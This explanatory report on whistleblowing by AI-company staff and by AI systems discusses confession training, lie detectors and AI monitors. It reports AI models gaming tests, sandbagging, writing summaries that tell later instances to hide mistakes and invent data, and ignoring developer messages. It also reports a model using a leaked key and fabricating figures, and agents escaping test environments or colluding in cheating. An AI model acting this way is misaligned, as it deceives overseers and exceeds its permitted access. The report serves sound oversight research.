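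OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the three shared and whether OpenAI had fired less critical employees for similar conduct.

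SB 53 might protect only part of what Korbak did. METR is not a public authority, so it is not on the law's list of recipients. The law could protect his warnings to managers if they concerned a catastrophic risk. If he sued and showed that those warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

This gap will matter more if developers keep their promises to embed outside evaluators. Evaluators depend on frank conversations with staff, and an engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed may answer only what she is asked. Lawmakers could fix this by extending legal protection to staff who report to accredited evaluators.

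A report that reaches an authority may still not lead to change. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the FTC that Microsoft's image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. According to Cortese and colleagues, the company allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

### What rewards achieved in cases of fraud

Corporate fraud cases offer better evidence about employees' reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed as a result.

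Financial rewards appear to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This is especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The comparison doesn't prove that rewards caused the gap, since healthcare fraud may be easier for staff to see. It also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed.

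The SEC's whistleblower award programme, which began in 2011, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. It awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in the 2024 financial year, according to its annual report. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the companies it newly affected, relative to a comparison group. This is evidence that the programme deters fraud, but only indirect evidence that the reports are accurate.

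Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward, and copying the SEC's percentages would achieve little in California. Even 30% of the maximum $1 million fine is only $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. The same share of a $300 million European fine would be $90 million. A reward system for AI would therefore need much larger fines or a separate fund.

There is less evidence on protecting staff without paying them to report. Danish air traffic controllers reported far more once they had immunity, but the same reform made reporting compulsory.

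### False reports, secrets and trust

Rewards and easy portals can attract bad reports. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. That many tips could overwhelm an AI agency with a small staff. But a false tip earns no award, because the SEC pays only after a successful case. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied lawsuits over fraud against the government and found that stronger financial incentives brought more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly worthless.

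An employee who expects to be fired might also file a report to protect herself. SB 53 allows a company to dismiss her for unrelated conduct, and the company has a good defence if it recorded her poor work before she reported. Without such records, it will struggle to defend the dismissal, even if it is telling the truth.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, with some reason, since a report on an AI model may describe how it works or how to attack it. A confidential report to an agency carries less risk than a leak to a newspaper. California exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Like many older protections, this immunity doesn't clearly cover reports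 of a danger that is still legal.

The objection about trust is harder to answer. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". Engineers who expect a colleague to forward every rough note may stop writing things down, as investigators of cyberattacks did when lawyers told them to. The day before OpenAI's statement, Wang argued that nobody can build advanced AI safely if the people closest to the risks are afraid to speak. Both fears are reasonable, and an overseer loses information whether staff stop keeping notes or are afraid to report what they know.

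The SEC's rules reduce the conflict by rewarding staff who go to their employer first. An employee who reports internally has 120 days to take the same information to the SEC, which then treats her as if she had reported to it on the day she told her employer. The company gets a chance to fix the problem, and she keeps her claim to an award. An AI agency would need a much shorter period, since even the slow news of the Medicare break-in reached the Prime Minister's office in 92 days.

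## AI systems that report on themselves and on each other

An AI agent has no job or shares to lose by reporting its own mistakes, and the text it is working from usually still contains a record of what it did. It could report on its own actions very accurately, but training can teach it to leave things out. Developers score a model's outputs during training and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If an answer that admits a mistake scores lower than one that hides it, the lower score acts like a sanction for reporting, and the model will hide mistakes more often.

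### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that sanction. The company trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a scoring system rates the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a "confession", a separate report on the answer it has just given.
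3. In the confession, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones. It assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. Another scoring system rates the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the score for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef who was trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to convince the scoring system that the lengths were right. In its confession, it reported that it had not followed the instruction on sentence length.

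*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a human offender, the model is rewarded for confessing and keeps whatever it gained by cheating.

### Why admitting pays

Barak and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, explain the incentive with a programming task. If a model has a 10% chance of solving the task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, cheating gets more reward on average. The system that scores confessions may be just as easy to trick, so a false denial would also succeed half the time. But a model that admits to cheating can point to the line of code that tricks the tests, which is easy to check. As long as the scoring system accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing gets more reward on average than a false denial.

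The table shows why the two scores have to stay separate. It assumes that the model has already cheated successfully, that a good answer and a good confession earn one point each, and that the scoring system accepts 90% of honest confessions.

| Scoring rule | Average points for admitting | Average points for denying |
|---|---|---|
| The confession never affects the answer's score | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
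| A model that admits cheating, or that fails to hide it, loses the answer's point | 0.9 | 50% of 2 = 1.0 |

Under the second rule, denying the cheating earns slightly more than admitting it, even though the scoring system is no easier to fool.

The separation resembles the waiver for pilots who report to NASA, but is more generous because it rewards a model for admitting even deliberate cheating, without any penalty. Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, which still charges companies that confess, confession training gives the model no reason to cheat less. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

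A developer will also want to act on what confessions reveal. If it used them to lower the scores of the answers they describe, it would in effect adopt the second rule in the table and could train the model to deny cheating. Fixing the faulty test would be safer, because the model could no longer raise its score by tricking the test, and confessing would still carry no penalty.

### What OpenAI measured

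OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in its confession training. The tasks were designed to provoke scheming, cheating, disobedience and invented facts. On average across the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% is the chance that the model both breaks instructions and fails to confess, not the share of violations that it fails to confess. In 1,000 runs, there would be 44 unconfessed violations. These would be 8.8% of all violations if the model broke instructions in 500 of those runs, but 44% if it broke them in only 100. An overseer would therefore also need the number of violations to work out how often the model fails to confess them.

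OpenAI's announcement does not give an overall rate of false confessions, in which a model admits to something it did not do. It describes errors in confessions as typically benign and the result of honest confusion.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from an experiment with a deliberately weak scoring system that was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick it with labels like those in the chef's letter. The same system scored the confessions. As training went on, the answers fooled it more often, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This fits the theory that telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing lie, at least when the truth is as simple as a word count.

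In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues somewhat improved the training and compared the model's confessions before and after it. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely reported misbehaviour wrongly. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had broken an instruction, whereas before it might have said it was unsure.

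Results got worse on a test of "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly). The model had read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often reported giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues class most of these cases as borderline. But the missing reason matters most to an overseer, because a model that deliberately gets arithmetic wrong needs a different response from one that can't do it.

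OpenAI itself designed, trained and tested the system, used relatively little computing power and data, and described the work as a proof of concept. Most related work from outside the company in 2026 tested other methods of getting honest reports, so confession training still needs an independent replication.

### What a model cannot confess

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Removing the penalty for confessing cannot help in those cases.

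The form of the confession also limits what it can reveal. Suppose OpenAI had asked for a confession from the agent that broke into the Medicare portal while researching spending on skin medicines. The agent would have listed the instructions it thought applied and checked its work against them. If it had not listed staying out of other people's servers, the agent could have reported full compliance without lying. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might honestly answer the questions its developer asks but not those the developer "did not know to ask".

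Researchers also struggle to tell whether a model knows that what it says is false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AISI give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might be lying, but it might also believe the claim or have only learned to produce those words. They reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to misbehave for experiments, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A test with such models may therefore measure whether they repeat a learned phrase rather than whether they are honest.

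To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they knew the truth. One had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Its reasoning mentioned her gender, and it used feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French. But when asked directly whether the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information.

### False confessions

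A model can also confess to something it has not done. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that many researchers use for such experiments, confessed falsely in 17.5% to 20% of cases. The newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of cases.

AI models can give false confessions that are detailed enough to seem true. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models that had been given hidden quirks and a control model that had none. The control model described specific, sinister-sounding goals, and the details depended largely on how the question was worded. Confession rates for the real quirks also varied greatly with the question. A detailed answer to a leading question may therefore be weak evidence about the model's goals.

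Agents sometimes act on false accusations too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which someone told them that their correct work contained a mistake. Depending on the model and set-up, the agents damaged the work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and make the harmful "correction". Stronger models often damaged the work even after finding evidence that they had been right.

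A simple rule about evidence suppressed the false confessions, and a separate check on live information cut measured harm by 74%. An overseer who suspects an agent should therefore ask for evidence before letting it repair anything.

### Other ways to get an honest answer

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a simpler kind of training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model on 770 short examples about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. They hoped the habit of admitting small errors would carry over to more serious matters.

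They then gave the model secret instructions. In one task, it had to arrange travel for a conference but book only American Airlines flights, even though these were far more expensive, and keep this preference hidden. Before the training, it always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it admitted having one almost every time, and falsely claimed one in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. It still carried out the secret instructions as often as before.

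However, the model revealed more when the researchers began with a multiple-choice question than when they asked an open one, and it revealed less when they asked about harm. The test was easier than many real cases because the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it could read. A tendency picked up during training would not be written down anywhere for the model to read.

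This method and OpenAI's both adjust the model that does the ordinary work, so honesty training could in theory make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest "persona" in an add-on that stays off while the model works. An auditor switches it on afterwards to ask questions, so the persona can be as suspicious as the auditor likes without affecting users.

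Lie detectors don't rely on the model's cooperation. Cooney and colleagues tested four. One checks the model's written reasoning, another examines the probabilities of its answers to follow-up questions, and two look for signs of lying in its internal calculations. The last three worked fairly well on models that had been told to lie, with a typical accuracy of 81% to 85%, averaged over lies and honest answers, where guessing would score 50%. On models that had learned to lie in training, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

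The detector that reads written reasoning still reached 82% on those models, but the researchers had given it an advantage by choosing models whose reasoning revealed the truth. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

### Summaries that mislead the next reader

Even an honest agent will give a false account if somebody has misinformed it. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task exceeds that limit, the agent writes a summary of its work, and a new copy of the model, called an instance, continues the task knowing only what the summary tells it about the earlier work.

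One of the six reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 found that, during training, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had written summaries instructing later instances to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Some told the next instance to disclose a problem only if asked, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report. Such instructions appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those by its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

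Suppose an agent is compiling a year of sales figures and cannot find March. It makes up a number and writes in its summary that all 12 months are complete. The next instance finishes the report and is then asked for a confession. As far as it can tell, the figures are genuine, so it honestly reports that it followed every instruction, and the reader still gets a false figure for March.

A small rate per summary can also affect many long tasks. If a task needs ten summaries and each has an independent 2.15% chance of containing such an instruction, about 20% of these tasks will contain at least one. The share would be lower if the instructions clustered in the same tasks, as they might when one instance copies another's notes.

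OpenAI thinks the behaviour arose because misleading answers earned higher scores in training. If so, the model did not need anything like a fear of punishment to start concealing mistakes. The scoring system rewarded answers that looked complete, and the summaries helped the model produce them.

In another of the six cases, an unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra wrote in 27 of its own summaries that it should ignore its developer's messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. A third model used somebody's leaked access key to look for earnings data and, when it failed to find the figures, invented them. Anyone who read only its final table would have had no reason to doubt them.

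An overseer can guard against this by keeping the full log where the agent can't edit it and checking a sample of summaries against it. OpenAI's monitor detected the instructions to conceal mistakes 40 days after the training run ended.

### When developers penalise visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is often the best evidence of why an agent did something, and monitors rely on it. According to Forkast, AISI found that monitors with access only to GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were significantly less reliable than those with access to its reasoning. The model's summaries for users often omitted or played down behaviour that was plainly labelled as cheating in its reasoning.

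If a developer reads such reasoning and penalises it, the system can avoid the penalty by changing its words, and its conduct may stay the same. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experimental work in which penalising visible reasoning made it less useful to monitors. The misconduct can continue after the evidence of it has gone, which leaves the developer worse off than before.

OpenAI's policy is not to score the chain of thought in training, but the company disclosed that it had accidentally done so with several released models, according to the news summary *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI said it found no clear evidence of harm. Tomek Korbak and several co-authors have described the chain of thought as a "fragile opportunity for AI safety". Confessions may be less fragile in one respect, since OpenAI found that they also worked when the model had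 written no reasoning.

However, confessions are not yet a replacement for the chain of thought. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors a confession instead of the chain of thought, or in addition to it, the monitors did worse in many tests and better in some. Many of these tests concerned what had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to show because they list broken instructions.

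METR (2026) found the misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because the model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR credited the company for not training against the chain of thought, for monitoring its internal use of the model extensively and for sharing what it found. According to The Decoder, METR also warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, the fall in the share of summaries with instructions to conceal mistakes, from 2.15% to 0.27%, could mean that GPT-6 Astra conceals less or that the monitor detects less of what it conceals.

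### Why the likeness to people is only an analogy

After courts made investigators' reports easier to obtain, lawyers told investigators to write fewer of them. A model penalised in training similarly writes reasoning that reveals less, but through a different process. The lawyers read a court ruling, predicted its effect on their clients and changed their advice. Training automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers so that higher-scoring outputs become more common. The result can look like caution even if nothing in the model anticipates or fears a penalty.

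Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the comparison with human deterrence as an analogy. They use words such as "believed" only to describe what a model writes in its reasoning, and make no claim about its mental states. The word "confession" should likewise not be taken to imply anything about a model's mental states.

Danish air traffic controllers began to file more reports soon after a new law promised them immunity, because they could read the law and trust it. Announcing an amnesty would have no comparable effect on an AI model that had already learned to conceal its mistakes. The developer would have to change how it scores the model and then test whether the reports had become more accurate.

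There is good evidence that scoring rules affect what models disclose and that training can make them admit more in tests. But it does not establish that a model which confesses to cheating on a word count would also confess to a serious plan it had learned to hide.

### AI monitors and the runs they miss

A separate AI system can check an agent's work without relying on the agent's honesty. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to review tens of millions of records from its internal coding agents. According to AINews, the model flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes, caught every incident staff had reported and found others they had missed.

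That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many incidents both the monitor and the staff missed. Staff tend to report the most visible incidents, which a monitor should also detect easily. Planting artificial incidents in the records would give a better estimate.

Users' reactions are another source of evidence. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do such work. It admitted this only after the frustrated user had waited for hours. More capable models were better at finding real problems and raised fewer false alarms. But the method cannot detect misconduct when there is no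 user to react, such as when an agent breaks into a stranger's website during a training run.

A monitor also can't catch misconduct in samples it doesn't check, and OpenAI's monitors checked only a fifth of the samples in some training runs. At that coverage, a monitor that recognises 90% of the misconduct in the samples it checks will catch 18% of one-off incidents. Checking every sample with the same monitor would raise this to 90%, whereas a perfect monitor that still checked only a fifth of samples would catch 20%.

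Overseers find some gaps only by luck. According to the blog thezvi, models that escaped their test environments mostly did so to announce that they had finished their work, which is how their developer found out. Any model that escaped for another reason and announced nothing may have gone undetected.

### Whether agents report their peers

Agents increasingly work in teams, so one agent may see another's misconduct before any monitor does. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested what agents do with that knowledge. They put 1,260 agents, built on seven models, into 420 teams. Each agent had a programming task that it could not complete honestly because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. In one task, the agent had to write a program to identify leap years, but a test wrongly counted 1900 as one.

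The researchers controlled a fourth team member. In some teams, it announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. In the rest, it said nothing. The researchers then checked whether agents in the first group of teams told the user about the cheating in their final reports.

| Model | Cheated after the fourth member admitted cheating | Reported the fourth member |
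|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 90% to 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 87% |
| The five other models | 77% to 100% | 0% to 20% |

The models that reported cheating were the ones that did not cheat. An overseer who relied on peer reports would therefore receive the most reports from teams of well-behaved agents and the fewest from teams where nearly every agent was cheating. Mixing models from different developers might help, but only if an honest agent could see what the others were doing.

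GPT-5.6 Sol agents never reported the fourth member because they never opened its message and so had no knowledge to withhold. Most had written the expected wrong answer into their code before the message arrived, and they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed.

Telling agents that a human auditor would review the chat did not significantly change how often they reported the cheating (31% and 29%). But it roughly doubled the share of agents that posted about their own tasks, from 3.2% to 6.3%, although the instructions forbade such posts. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to "the team lead". The agents may have treated a monitored chat as a place to report problems, though only 60 of them posted anything.

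The chat also spread misconduct. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 78% cheated when the team's fourth member was silent, 98% when it admitted cheating and 45% when it described an honest approach. Some agents then justified cheating as "the team norm". Letting agents talk so that they can report one another may therefore also help misconduct spread.

Ozer and colleagues counted reports only where the fourth member had admitted cheating, so the experiment measured missed reports but not false ones. The cheating was also easy to detect, because the member admitted it in plain words. Nobody had told the agents to report their peers, so a clear instruction might have produced more reports.

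An AI system assigned only to monitor may be more reliable than one that is also working on a task. Ozer and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether final reports mentioned the cheating, and its verdicts closely matched a human coder's. The same model that ignored its peer's message during a task could recognise an accusation when asked to look for one, although this is much easier than spotting misconduct in a log.

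*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rewarding agents for reporting others, perhaps from a "bounty pool". Some of these agents would work alongside their peers, while others would only watch. The paper argues that reports need not be perfect, since even a probable sign of misconduct could trigger an audit. However, an agent rewarded for every accusation has a reason to make too many. The reward should therefore depend on whether the audit confirms the report, just as the SEC pays human whistleblowers only when a case succeeds. A false accusation could waste an auditor's time, and the accused agent could respond by damaging correct work.

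Agents might also report the people or companies that run them. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that society should protect whistleblowing by artificial agents and perhaps require it, with checks on each report and safeguards against false ones. The paper does not test this proposal. An agent that sees only part of a company's records could easily mistake a lawful payment for a bribe, and no measured rate of such errors supports letting agents report directly to the authorities.

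### How many alerts 30,000 agents produce

Even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents that each complete one task a day, and one task in 10,000 involves serious misconduct. That makes three serious incidents a day. A monitor that reads every task, catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent tasks would raise about 300 false alarms a day and an average of 2.7 correct ones.

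It will correctly flag an average of 2.7 incidents a day and wrongly flag about 300 tasks, so only about one alert in 112 will be real. If each alert takes a person ten minutes to check, the company will need about 50 hours of checking a day, or six to seven full-time staff with no days off.

The table compares this monitor with two improvements. The first is a monitor that raises a tenth as many false alarms. The second keeps the original monitor but passes its alerts to another monitor, which confirms 90% of the real incidents and 5% of the false alarms.

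| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Checking time a day | Incidents missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false alarms | 303 | 1 in 112 | 50 hours | 9 of 90 |
| One monitor, 0.1% false alarms | 33 | 1 in 12 | 5.5 hours | 9 of 90 |
| Two monitors in sequence | 17 | 1 in 7 | 3 hours | 17 of 90 |

The second monitor removes most of the work but nearly doubles the number of missed incidents, because both monitors have to flag each one. The calculation assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Two copies of the same model would probably wrongly flag many of the same innocent tasks, and far more false alarms would get through.

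A false-alarm rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. An earlier study reported that one lie detector caught at least 96% of lies at that rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in how the published code set the alarm threshold. The corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

Confessions would add to the reports that staff have to check. If 2.5% of innocent agents confessed falsely, the upper end of the range for the Qwen models, the company would receive about 750 false confessions a day. Staff could check these faster if each one had to cite a line in the log, because they could dismiss a confession as soon as they saw that the line was harmless or missing.
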